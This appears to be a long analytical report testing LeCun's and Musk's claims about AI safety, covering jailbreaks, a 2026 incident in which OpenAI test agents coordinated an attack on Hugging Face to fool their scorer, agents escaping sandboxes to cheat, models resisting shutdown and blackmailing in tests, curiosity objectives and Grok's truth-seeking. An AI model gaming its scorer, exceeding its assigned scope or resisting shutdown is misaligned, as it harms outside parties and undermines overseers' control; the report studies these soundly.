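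LeCun's forecast about tools was wrong. AI agents now routinely run code and install software. Planning is harder to judge, because LeCun wrote that language models do not "really" plan, and he can always set a higher standard for real planning. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) had already pointed out that accumulating errors show only how a model can fail to carry out a plan, not that it has no plan. METR then saw a great deal of planning when it studied the agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinator agent that sent hundreds of assignments to others and tried to stop them from duplicating work. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. The project was illicit and much of it failed, but dividing labour among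 hundreds of agents for several days requires planning.

LeCun's main forecast about ability, that language models will never reach human-like intelligence, is still open. He repeated it at Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), which also reported that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis considered current systems "nowhere near" that level. Amodei predicted there that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, which can be checked in January 2027. In a September talk in Paris, covered in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), LeCun said that an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge one day, but not in the next three years. He said only such an intelligence could bring the dangers that Amodei describes. Alliancy's reporter concluded that, if so, the AI to worry about would be the world models LeCun is building.

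### How well fine-tuning controls a model

LeCun wrote in his slides that language models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." In Seoul he made a milder claim. 박 quotes him as saying that developers can fine-tune the models not to give dangerous answers. The two statements are compatible if he now means that fine-tuning usually works, but his claim in the slides was stronger than that.

"Usually" is a fair description of the evidence. Fine-tuned models refuse most dangerous requests, but people still find wordings, called jailbreaks, that get round the refusals. LeCun's explanation, that no training set can cover everything people might ask, is good. A model that refuses correctly 99.9% of the time would still give a thousand bad answers to a million dangerous requests. Attackers get bad answers more often than this average suggests, because they search for the requests that training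 missed, just as a planner tends to find the errors in its world model.

Agents have also failed when nobody was trying to trick them. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had seen agents escape their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. This supports LeCun's view that training gives a model only a tendency to stay within bounds. But he blames the most serious case on the people who ran the agents.

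### Did the Hugging Face agents do what they were asked?

After agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun said that the sandboxes were badly built and that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do".

The reports largely support LeCun about the sandboxes. OpenAI wrote that it intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most of its training and testing, but here they did not. A monitoring tool had already flagged suspicious activity in June. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The contents page of OpenAI's technical report nevertheless includes a heading about conducting such evaluations "in a secure environment". Forlini noted that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reached a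 conclusion much like LeCun's, calling the incident the "responsibility of OpenAI management".

The claim that the agents did as they were asked is much less accurate. OpenAI gave each agent a security exercise to solve, and nobody told any of them to attack another company. Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible. METR found that agents with impossible exercises usually started the search for ways to cheat, and that the attack grew out of an effort to fool the program that scored them. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in contact with one another took part. They seemed to want mainly to understand how the scorer worked and, to a lesser extent, to steal the answers.

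METR also describes agents that joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that some asked whether an action was "within scope" and that one suggested the group needed permission. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI itself called the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security, and traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months earlier.

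LeCun has a better argument if "asked" refers to what the training rewarded. Developers had trained the agents to earn high scores, and OpenAI called the main model involved the "highly-persistent internal model". On that view, the agents kept pursuing the score because developers had rewarded persistence, and the score did not reflect effects on other people's computers. This is plausible, but it describes a badly specified objective, the same problem Byrnes and Russell fear in LeCun's own machine. A planner that minimises a cost would have the same reason to attack the scorer unless someone had thought to write a guardrail against it.

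Even that reading doesn't explain all of the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, describes agents that deliberately ended their own runs to give the others information about the scorer, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. It also reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer.

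The evidence on motive is limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". They inferred motives mostly from the reasoning that the attacking agents wrote down as they worked, which may not reveal everything that drives a model's behaviour. But nobody asked for the attack, and the evidence for that doesn't depend on the agents' motives or written reasoning.

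The attack does favour LeCun's architecture in one respect, because some agents recognised the limits of their task and exceeded them anyway. LeCun wants a rule that the machine must satisfy before it can act, and a working rule against leaving the assigned scope would have stopped the attack whatever the agents concluded about it. Engineers would still have to define "scope" well enough for a machine to apply it, but at least some of the language models here seem to have worked out what was in scope.

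### Does self-preservation appear without anyone building it in?

LeCun also predicted that machines will not develop a drive to dominate unless someone builds it in, and he takes the same view of other drives. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he pointed out that orangutans are intelligent but mostly solitary, and concluded that the wish for company is "not part of intelligence".

In tests during 2025 and 2026, some language models resisted being shut down or replaced in invented scenarios, in one case by blackmailing a fictional employee. Clearer instructions often made such behaviour rarer. Researchers disagree about whether it shows a drive for self-preservation.

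Yoshua Bengio has warned that machines with their own "preservation goals" could put humanity at risk of extinction within ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*).

Others think the models are continuing a story. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, a Noema essay written with Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) calls language models "plot extenders". The scenario sets up a story in which a threatened machine fights back, and the model continues it. Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, argues that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself. It imagines a machine with general intelligence that carries out a command to an absurd extreme, but a truly general intelligence would question the command. He thinks language models can't do this, so he attributes what looks like rebellion to the limits of their intelligence.

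The Hugging Face agents don't fit that argument easily. Some questioned the plan because it was out of scope, and the attack went ahead anyway. Archer could answer that writing "is this within scope?" is only another line in the story. Whether the agents were only continuing a story may matter to a philosopher, but it makes no difference to the company under attack. A model that continues a story about blackmail will send a real threat if it controls a real email account.

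Unclear instructions are a simpler explanation for why models resist shutdown. In a typical test, the model has to finish a task while someone prepares to switch it off, and the model is not told which matters more. A model that keeps working may have misjudged the priority without having any wish to survive. If confusion is the cause, the resistance should disappear when the instructions clearly put the shutdown first. If the model is role-playing, the resistance should fade when the scenario has no dramatic cues. A real drive to survive should persist through both changes. Clearer instructions often help, so confusion probably accounts for a good part of the results, though not necessarily all of them.

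The agents' behaviour in July also fits LeCun's prediction in one respect. They were under little outside control for days, and some volunteered to end their own runs, which a survival instinct would not lead them to do. But whatever the cause, they also took on a goal that nobody had given them, serving what they called the "collective". People who worry about AI have never thought that survival was the only dangerous goal.

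LeCun's prediction is harder to defend given his own view that language models mimic the behaviour in their training data. Human writing is full of people and fictional machines that fight to stay alive, so a good mimic should sometimes do the same without any engineer intending it. He could restrict the prediction to machines of his own design, which would get their goals from a cost function and so wouldn't learn self-preservation from human writing. But they would still have the coffee robot's reason to avoid being switched off, which is that a machine can't achieve its goal once it is off.

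## Would a maximally curious, truth-seeking AI protect humans?

LeCun expects machines to have only the drives that engineers give them. Musk would give them a drive to understand the universe, and he expects this to be good for people. LeCun set out his ideas at length in a 2022 paper, but Musk has never done so for his, so testing Musk's idea means piecing it together from three years of talks and interviews.

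### What Musk has said since 2023

In April 2023 Musk told Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, that OpenAI was training its AI to lie and that he would build a rival called "TruthGPT". He argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate people, because they are an interesting part of it. He compared this to how humans treat chimpanzees, which they could wipe out but choose to protect.

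The name disappeared, but the idea became xAI's mission. At the company's launch talk that July, according to Readwise's transcript, Musk said that humanity was probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together. He described truth-seeking as reducing the error between what the AI thinks is true and what is true. He said he wouldn't teach an AI morality because doing so risks producing the exact opposite, which he called the "Waluigi problem" after the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi. He thought nobody could invert an AI devoted to physical truth in this way, because physics has no opposite.

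By late 2025 Musk was listing three values, "Truth and beauty and curiosity," which Newsio (2025) quotes from a podcast with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath. The quotation website Quotewise attributes a longer, undated version to him, in which truth keeps the AI from going insane, curiosity makes it foster humanity, and a sense of beauty makes the future great. He doesn't seem to have explained how a sense of beauty would do this. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes one of Musk's reasons for not programming morality into an AI, that somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and the same objection applies to beauty.

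Musk's fullest statement came in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI must be curious and must exist to understand the universe, so it would want intelligence to spread and to last. It would also want to know what becomes of humanity, so it would want humanity to continue. Musk did not expect people to be in charge. He thought AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, after which the human share of intelligence would shrink to less than 1%. In July he told The Economist that people were unlikely to be in control in ten years, and that even if a stop button existed "we probably shouldn't press it", according to the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

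In August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, and Musk addressed its staff by video. According to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, he told them that his AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing. He also reportedly said that AI models would inevitably become too capable for humans to control. Vesti.bg's *Мъск*, a Bulgarian account of the report, adds that he concluded that SpaceX's AI unit had to build such models before its competitors did. Gizmodo notes that the report relies on five anonymous insiders, but Musk had told The Economist much the same thing about control on the record three weeks earlier.

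Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that if nobody can control such an AI, it can't matter who builds it first. But the builder can still matter, just as upbringing matters even though parents can't control a grown-up child. Hong (2026), in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*, reported that Musk used the same comparison that month, when he told SpaceX employees that they would "effectively be the parents of the AI" because Grok would learn from their work.

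The remark to Cursor's staff therefore fits what Musk said at the start. His plan for a machine that people could not command was always to make it curious, and at the launch talk he warned that a superintelligence "could end up being in charge". His response to the danger has changed much more. In 2023 he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, and that a delay of six to twelve months would be worthwhile if it made AI safer. In 2026 he wanted his staff to go faster, though he also proposed that rival companies review one another's models before release, as Fortune (2026) reported.

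Racing to be first makes sense only if Musk's company is more likely than its rivals to instil the right values, and if the first such AI keeps its lead. Racing also leaves less time to check the AI's values, which is a serious problem if nobody can correct them later. Alexander made the related argument in 2023 that if Musk built an AI that followed his orders, he could order it to be curious and order it to stop if it began dissecting people, but he could not reverse his decision if he built one that was curious above all.

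### The argument from curiosity

Musk's case for curiosity needs at least four premises.

1. Developers can make curiosity the ruling value of an AI.
2. The AI keeps curiosity as a final value as it becomes more capable, instead of seeking knowledge only when knowledge is useful for something else.
3. Humans are the most interesting thing available to it.
4. An AI preserves what interests it and leaves it to flourish.

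If all four are true, a maximally curious superintelligence would keep people alive and well. But Musk told Patel that "these things are only probabilities, they're not certainties." If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 41%. People might still survive if a premise were false, but not because of the AI's curiosity.

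Alexander doubts the first premise, because many different values could produce the behaviour that developers reward, and watching that behaviour would not show which value an AI had learned. Suppose developers reward an AI for acting curious, and it searches for lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It may have learned to value knowing where every atom in the solar system is. Once it was powerful enough, such an AI might prefer an empty solar system, because it could then know everything about it. Or it may be curious only about things that already exist, and so forbid people to have children, because children would make the world more complicated.

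Every developer has this problem, whatever value they choose, and Alexander wrote that it is no worse for Musk. But he expected parts of Musk's plan to make it harder to solve in practice. A company can test an obedient AI on ordinary office work long before much depends on it, whereas it is unclear how a curious AI would help with such work. Musk made a similar point when he told Patel that a Tesla shouldn't have too much intelligence because it might get bored with being a car.

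A remark Musk made in October 2026 is also hard to reconcile with the first premise. After reading the logs of Grok's reinforcement learning, he said the model seemed to be answering with a gun to its head. He promised to use the method more carefully because a tortured superintelligence might want revenge, according to a Russian report, *Пытать суперинтеллект — не лучшая затея. Он может захотеть отомстить* (2026). Whether or not Grok can resent anything, Musk evidently thinks training could accidentally instil a wish for revenge, which would be a value that nobody at xAI had chosen.

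The second premise conflicts with how curiosity mostly works in people. They usually want a fact because it helps them get something else. Decision theorists measure this as the value of information:

value of information = (expected result if you learn the fact first) − (expected result if you choose now).

An AI whose training rewards completed tasks has reason to seek knowledge that can improve its choices. It has no such reason to seek knowledge that can't, just as a commuter who will take the train whatever the forecast gains nothing as a traveller from learning it. Such an AI would lose interest in people once knowing more about them no longer helped. Musk's argument requires an AI that values knowledge for its own sake, like a child who learns everything about dinosaurs without expecting to use it.

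That child is also choosy, and may be bored by history homework. Most people are far more interested in what one friend said about another than in how many electrons a carbon atom shares, although the second fact explains much more of the world. An AI with human-style curiosity would have to reproduce these preferences for billions of people who disagree about them. Writing them down is about as hard as writing down what people value in general, which a simple goal like curiosity was meant to avoid.

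### Three ways to measure curiosity

Researchers have given AI systems simpler forms of curiosity that don't depend on human tastes. They add a reward for exploring, usually called an intrinsic reward. There are three common ways to calculate it.

*Prediction error.* The system predicts what it will see next and earns a reward equal to its squared error, r = ‖predicted state − actual state‖², so it earns more when the outcome surprises it.

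*Information gain.* The system keeps a set of hypotheses about how the world works, with a probability for each, and earns a reward when an observation changes those probabilities. The reward it can expect from an action is

expected gain = H(outcome) − average of H(outcome, if a given hypothesis is true),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Tossing a coin that the system knows to be fair has an outcome uncertain by 1 bit, but the outcome would be just as uncertain if it knew everything about the coin, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If the coin has either two heads or two tails and the system doesn't know which, the first toss gains 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and later tosses gain nothing.

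Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, proposed rewarding a system for "compression progress", which means finding shorter descriptions of what it has seen. If the system needs 1,000 bits to store its observations and then finds a rule that lets it store them in 100, its reward is 900, the number of bits saved. The rule brings no further reward.

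| What the AI is watching | Prediction error | Information gain | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that it knows to be random | High for ever | None | None |
| A clock that it fully understands | None | None | None |
| A society that is new to it | High at first | High at first | High at first |

The first row describes a failure that Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards, Deepak Pathak and colleagues demonstrated in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They rewarded agents only for prediction error in 54 environments, many of them video games, and the agents learned to play surprisingly well without seeing a score. They then put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel at random. The agent could never predict the next picture, so it earned a reward each time it changed the channel. This drastically slowed learning to reach the maze's goal, although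 some agents got there after much longer training.

Alexander had the same worry on a larger scale. An AI that valued complexity might replace people with random noise, which is more complex than they are. He called the scenario exaggerated, and it applies only to the cruder measures, since information gain and compression progress both give noise a score of zero.

Those better measures have a drawback for humans, however, because the reward stops once the AI has learned all it can from a subject. An AI rewarded for prediction error might watch people forever because it could never predict them perfectly, but one rewarded for compression progress would move on when it stopped finding new patterns in them. Musk's proposal needs a measure that keeps rewarding the AI for studying humanity but doesn't reward it for watching noise, and he hasn't said what that measure would be.

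The video game agents also developed a form of self-preservation. Burda and colleagues noticed that the agents tended to avoid dying, even though nobody had rewarded survival, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had already seen many times. Musk similarly told Patel that an AI can't understand the universe if it doesn't exist. He meant this as a reason for the AI to value intelligence, but it is also a reason for the AI to prevent people from switching it off, as Russell's coffee robot would.

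Exploring can also be dangerous to the explorer. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter studied agents that are guaranteed to end up acting as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate. They proved that if the world always offers some way to be destroyed or disabled, such an agent will be destroyed or disabled with probability 1, because a guarantee that covers every such environment requires the agent never to stop trying things.

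For example, suppose one untested button is fatal, and an agent presses it with probability 1/t at step t, starting from step 2. The agent's chance of surviving through step T is 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × (T−1)/T = 1/T, which is 0.1% after a thousand steps. An agent that presses with probability 1/t² instead always has more than a 50% chance of surviving. But if the button had led to the best outcome, the second agent might never have found out.

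The theorem is an argument against making an AI maximally curious, but it doesn't apply to every curious AI, and a superintelligence could rule out many dangerous experiments by thinking about them. People live in the same world as the agent, so an experiment that is disastrous for the agent may well be disastrous for them too. To make curiosity safer, Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent that explores by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more.

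### Interesting compared with what?

Musk defends the third premise by comparing people with rocks. He told Patel that Mars is "kind of boring" and that people are more interesting. Patel answered that rocks were the wrong comparison, since the AI could turn the Earth into something that might be even more interesting. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, similarly objected that Musk considers only trivial alternatives.

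Suppose an AI scores each possible use of the Earth by how much it expects to learn in the next century. It would learn something from people, but it would also learn from laboratories, telescopes and computers built on the same land with the same energy.

| Use of the Earth | Learned from people | Learned from other research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barren rock | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Eight billion free people, with laboratories on what they leave over | 100 | 300 | 400 |
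| Ten million people on a reserve, laboratories elsewhere | 70 | 495 | 565 |
| No people, laboratories everywhere | 0 | 500 | 500 |

As Musk says, the AI would learn far more from humanity than from barren rock. Exterminating people isn't its best choice, since it would learn less from the last few laboratories than from the last few million people. The reserve scores highest. Free humanity would score higher only if the AI expected to learn more than 265 points' worth from it, so freedom and greater numbers together would have to add more than 195 points to the reserve's 70.

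Musk replied to Patel that the AI needs "scope" as well as "scale". He argued that killing everyone would free only enough resources to increase the number of robots slightly, and the AI would lose all the information humanity holds. This is a better argument than the one about rocks, and the table can show when it works. Suppose the AI already ran vast laboratories across the solar system, so that further research on Earth would add only a hundredth as much. Free humanity would then score 103 and the reserve about 75. The Earth catches only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could gather the rest would lose very little by leaving the planet alone.

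An AI would start out confined to Earth, where the first set of numbers would apply, and it could fence people in before it had anywhere else to go. Zvi also rejected Musk's claim that the robots would all be identical and therefore dull. An AI that cared about variety could make its robots different from one another.

Musk's definition of truth-seeking raises a further difficulty, because an AI can reduce the error between its beliefs and the facts either by studying the facts or by making them simpler. Musk says that an AI trying to understand the universe would ask where humanity will go, and Zvi observes that the question is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Curiosity would instead draw the AI toward things it can't yet predict. Musk treats truth-seeking and curiosity as nearly the same value, but if developers wrote both into an AI as formulas, the outcome could depend on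 how much weight each received.

### What happens to the things scientists study

The fourth premise is that interest leads to good treatment. Alexander replied that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and that this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI interested in people could let half of them flourish and make the rest suffer as a control group. It could dissect a few thousand to learn the basics, then simulate the others using few resources. Researchers have built colonies of contented, healthy rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, Alexander wrote, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats swim before they drown.

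Musk offered chimpanzees as his counterexample. He told Patel that humans could exterminate them but have set up protected zones instead. Patel asked whether that was the best people could hope for. Conservationists think that more than a million chimpanzees lived in Africa a century ago and that fewer than 300,000 do now, mostly because people wanted the forest for other purposes. Out of curiosity, people have protected some chimpanzees and harmed others. American laboratories infected them with hepatitis for decades, and the National Institutes of Health ended its support for such research only in 2015, after years of moral objections. Chimpanzees were still as interesting as ever, so something other than curiosity must have changed.

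Musk's view of simulations weakens his argument that a curious AI would protect humans. He told Patel that we may be living in a simulation, and that whoever runs it would end it if it became boring, just as people stop dull simulations. If curious observers behave this way, humans would survive only as long as they stayed entertaining.

The best defence of the premise is that an AI could learn more from free people than from captive ones. Animals behave differently in cages, and people behave differently when they know someone is watching them. Free societies keep producing new art, science and disagreements, while a thousand people in tanks would soon stop doing anything new. Extinction can't be undone, so an AI that doesn't know what questions it will ask in a century has good reason to keep real humans alive. The AI could also reject Alexander's simulations as a substitute, because a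 simulation that uses little computing power contains only what its maker already understood about people.

This makes total extinction less likely, and probably the tanks too, but it gives much less reason to expect that humans would flourish. Biologists who study wild animals try not to disturb them, and they usually let a starving fox die. An AI that valued humanity as an undisturbed natural experiment might likewise withhold a cure it had found during an epidemic, because the cure would spoil the data. Musk predicts an age of abundance in which people can have anything they can think of, but a curious observer would have no particular reason to provide it.

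### The argument from truth

Musk's second argument is about what makes an AI dangerous, and it doesn't depend on whether people are interesting. His example is HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills most of its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

1. Developers who train an AI to state or protect falsehoods give it conflicting aims.
2. A capable AI with conflicting aims is likely to resolve the conflict in a dangerous way.
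3. An AI trained only to seek and tell the truth has no such conflict.

Musk drew the lesson "Don't make the AI lie" from the story of HAL. In his telling, HAL was ordered to take the astronauts to the monolith, an alien object, and to keep them from knowing about it. HAL worked out that it could obey both orders by delivering the astronauts dead.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that falsehood is one source of danger. An AI with no falsehoods to defend could still be dangerous for other reasons. Musk's argument needs the stronger claim that such an AI would be safe, or at least much safer, and the example doesn't support that claim.

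Zvi read the story differently, as a case of an AI doing what people asked instead of what they wanted. Musk's own summary fits that reading well. HAL's two orders didn't conflict, since it could have obeyed both. The problem was that neither order mentioned the astronauts' lives. If HAL had no secret to keep but faced some other hard limit, such as too little oxygen for the whole crew, it would again have a reason to kill, without any lie. If it still had to keep the secret but was also ordered to bring everyone back alive, it could decline to discuss the mission without lying, as doctors do when someone asks about another patient.

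Musk gave a better version of the lesson at the launch talk, when he also said that people shouldn't give an AI impossible objectives. The Hugging Face attack is evidence for that, because the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible exercises. Nobody had ordered the agents to defend a falsehood, so the attack supports Musk's warning about conflicting demands more than his warning about lying.

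Alexander also tested the Waluigi problem. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard to oppose Nazism, so if training a value risked flipping it, ChatGPT should sometimes have started praising Hitler. He asked it to praise a series of historical figures and then Hitler, and it refused the last request. One person's chat is weak evidence. Alexander added that if such flips were common, a curious AI would also be at risk of one, and would then prefer moon rocks to people.

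A truth-seeking AI could also be turned into a deceptive one more easily than Musk supposes. Nobody can reverse the laws of physics, but anyone who knows the right answer can state a wrong one, and the better they know it, the more convincingly they can lie. Musk uses "truth-seeking" to mean both accuracy (an AI's beliefs match the facts) and honesty (its statements match its beliefs), but an AI needs only accuracy to succeed at physics.

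Patel objected that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered real physics, yet nobody would have wanted those governments to become more powerful. Musk answered that scientists stuck in a bad system do their physics within it, and said the Nazis had put Wernher von Braun, the rocket engineer, on death row for wanting to go to the moon. Historians give a milder account, in which the Gestapo arrested him in 1944 and held him for about two weeks. Von Braun's rigor about rockets didn't stop him from then returning to work on the V-2, a weapon that concentration camp prisoners built in conditions that killed thousands of them.

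Patel then asked what would stop an AI from lying about its work if its training rewarded it whenever it seemed to succeed. "Reality is the best verifier," Musk said, since a badly designed rocket will blow up. A test flight can expose a bad design, but it won't reveal that the AI skipped a safety check that matters on one flight in a thousand, or that it gave the engineers a false reason for its choice of fuel. Musk conceded that people can be fooled, and pointed out that other people fool them all the time. He proposed developing tools that let engineers look inside an AI and trace where a deception came from, and he praised Anthropic's work on them. Those tools would help to align any AI, whatever its goal.

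The best argument for the truth half of Musk's proposal is probably that honesty would make an AI much easier to oversee. If an AI always told the truth about its plans, people could find a bad goal in time, including a badly chosen form of curiosity. If the AI in the table above were planning a human reserve, its makers could find out by asking. This would work only if they asked the right question, the AI knew its own motives and was willing to answer, and they were able to stop it. But honesty protects people by helping them keep control, which Musk expects them to lose.

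One philosophical reply is that if there are moral truths, an AI that seeks all truths will find them, and if knowing them is enough to motivate it, it will behave well without moral training. This would make sense of Musk's refusal to program morality, though he hasn't made the argument himself. Both conditions are controversial. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, about 62% accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. Respondents split almost evenly on whether moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them. Many people seem to know that something is wrong and do it anyway, and high intelligence wouldn't obviously prevent a machine from doing the same.

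Even a machine that acted on moral truth might disappoint its makers by concluding that the interests of a trillion AIs outweigh those of eight billion people. Musk seems partly prepared to accept that. He told Patel that the important thing was consciousness, ideally including human consciousness, and that he wanted to make sure humans were "along for the ride".

### Seeking truth without pursuing goals

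Yoshua Bengio also wants AI to seek the truth, but without goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and twelve colleagues, including Michael Cohen, who worked on the curiosity theorem, propose a "Scientist AI". One part of it produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Without goals in the world, it would have no reason to stay running, collect resources or preserve species it finds interesting.

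The system is meant to keep every plausible theory in play and weight each by its probability:

P(answer) = sum over theories of P(theory, given the data) × P(answer, if the theory is true).

Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AIs. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action will cause serious harm, and blocks it if the chance is too high. Suppose one theory has a 90% probability and puts the risk of harm at 0.1%, while a rival theory with a 10% probability puts it at 20%. The combined risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action. A system that used only the more probable theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow the action, just as LeCun's planner allows harmful actions when its world model confidently predicts the wrong outcome.

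The proposal shares some difficulties with LeCun's guardrails, since somebody still has to define harm. A system that answers questions accurately will also answer them for people with bad intentions. Someone could even turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next and doing it. Companies will want to do that, because agents are worth more than systems that only give advice. Bengio founded a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea outside those commercial pressures.

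Musk, by contrast, wants an AI that acts. He told Patel that Grok would direct Tesla's humanoid robots and assign them to build factories. Such an AI has to choose actions, and if it chooses them mainly to learn, people's safety depends on what it is trying to learn. Bengio's version keeps the best-supported part of Musk's idea, that an AI should have accurate beliefs and report them honestly, and doesn't rely on the four premises about curiosity.

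### What Musk's account predicts

No maximally curious superintelligence exists, so nobody can test Musk's main claim yet. But some predictions about present systems follow from his account, especially about Grok, which xAI says it trains to seek the truth.

1. Grok should be more accurate and more honest than its rivals, most clearly where the truth is unpopular. According to The News International, Musk wants AI to pass a "Galileo test" by telling the truth however few people accept it. Being unpopular isn't enough to pass. Galileo was right that the Earth goes round the Sun, but he also insisted that its motion caused the tides and dismissed the correct idea that the Moon did. A fair test would use questions with answers that later evidence has settled, and would include questions on which the true answer embarrasses Musk. If Grok did no better than other models, or shaded its answers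 to suit its owner, the prediction would fail.

2. An AI trained to seek truth should behave decently without separate moral training. Musk told Patel that political correctness, by which he means making an AI say things it doesn't believe, could make it "go insane and do terrible things". So a model with few restrictions should cause no more harm than its heavily trained rivals, and probably less. If xAI had to add restrictions after harmful incidents, that would count against him. His plan for Grok to inherit the beliefs of SpaceX's staff already suggests that he doesn't expect truth to supply everything.

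3. An AI should become less dangerous when nobody requires it to say false things. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a model the same task and ordering one of them to deceive its users. If Musk is right, the copy with those orders should misbehave more often in other ways too, and the honest copy should rarely do anything dangerous. The first result would support his warning about HAL. Only the second would support his claim that truth-seeking makes an AI safe.

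## Has Grok turned out to be truth-seeking?

Musk's first prediction is that an AI trained to seek truth will be more accurate and more honest than its rivals, especially where the truth is unpopular. Grok has been available since late 2023, so researchers have had time to test this. They can measure its accuracy and honesty separately and, with more difficulty, judge its independence, meaning whether its answers would be the same under a different owner. A company spokesman who knows why a rocket exploded and falsely blames the weather has accurate beliefs, but he is neither honest nor independent.

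### What xAI means by truth-seeking

The most concrete evidence of what xAI means by truth-seeking is in Grok's system prompts, which the company began to publish in May 2025. In the prompt for the version that answers posts on X, xAI told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", not to defer blindly to "mainstream authority or media", and to hold only to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality", as techyes reported. Two months later xAI changed the wording. According to Fortune (2025), the company then told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them.

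The May wording tells Grok to check what newspapers report, whereas the July wording tells it what to conclude about their opinions before it has checked anything. The July wording is a poor instruction for a truth-seeker, even if many newspapers are biased.

xAI also uses truth-seeking to mean political balance in its model cards, the documents in which a developer reports a model's test results. It wrote in the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that it "aims to build truth-seeking models" and so tests Grok for "soft bias". Testers ask mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. Another AI model compares the two answers for tone, hedging and moral language, and scores each pair 0 (no bias), 0.5 (some) or 1 (significant). This is a sensible test of fairness, but it doesn't test truth, because a model that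 gave the same wrong figures in the same calm tone both times would get a perfect score.

By August 2026 the emphasis had changed again. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* ties the "mission of truth-seeking" to factual correctness, up-to-date information and verifiability, which is closest to the ordinary meaning. Musk uses the phrase to sell the product. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, as he had described earlier versions.

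### How accurate is Grok?

On the company's own tests, Grok is about as accurate as its main rivals and has sometimes beaten them. The table combines two tests from the Grok 4.6 model card. One measures the hallucination rate, which is how often a model makes unsupported or invented claims when asked for information. The other, DeepSearchQA, consists of questions that need several rounds of searching.

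| Model | Hallucination rate | DeepSearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0.98% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1% | 87.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.7% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 75.0% |

Grok 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate of the four models for which one was reported, and only GPT-5.5 did better on the search test. Its successor, Grok 4.6, did worse on both tests. The comparison is also more favorable to Grok than it could have been, because SpaceXAI uses the older Claude Opus 4.8 for facts, although the same card compares Grok 4.6 with the newer Opus 5 on engineering tasks. A model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer, since the rate counts only unsupported claims, and the card doesn't report how often each model declined.

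The search figures come from SpaceXAI's own implementation of the test, and they differ between its two cards. The chapter on factuality in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists scores of 38.4% for Grok 4.5 and 40.7% for Opus 4.8. These are also the scores it lists for the two models on an unrelated database test, so they are probably a copying mistake.

A truth-seeker should also know how much it doesn't know. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) tests this with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that defeats most models most of the time. Grok gives each answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%. The testers sort the answers into ten bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers:

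calibration error = √( Σ (share of answers in band) × (average confidence − accuracy)² ).

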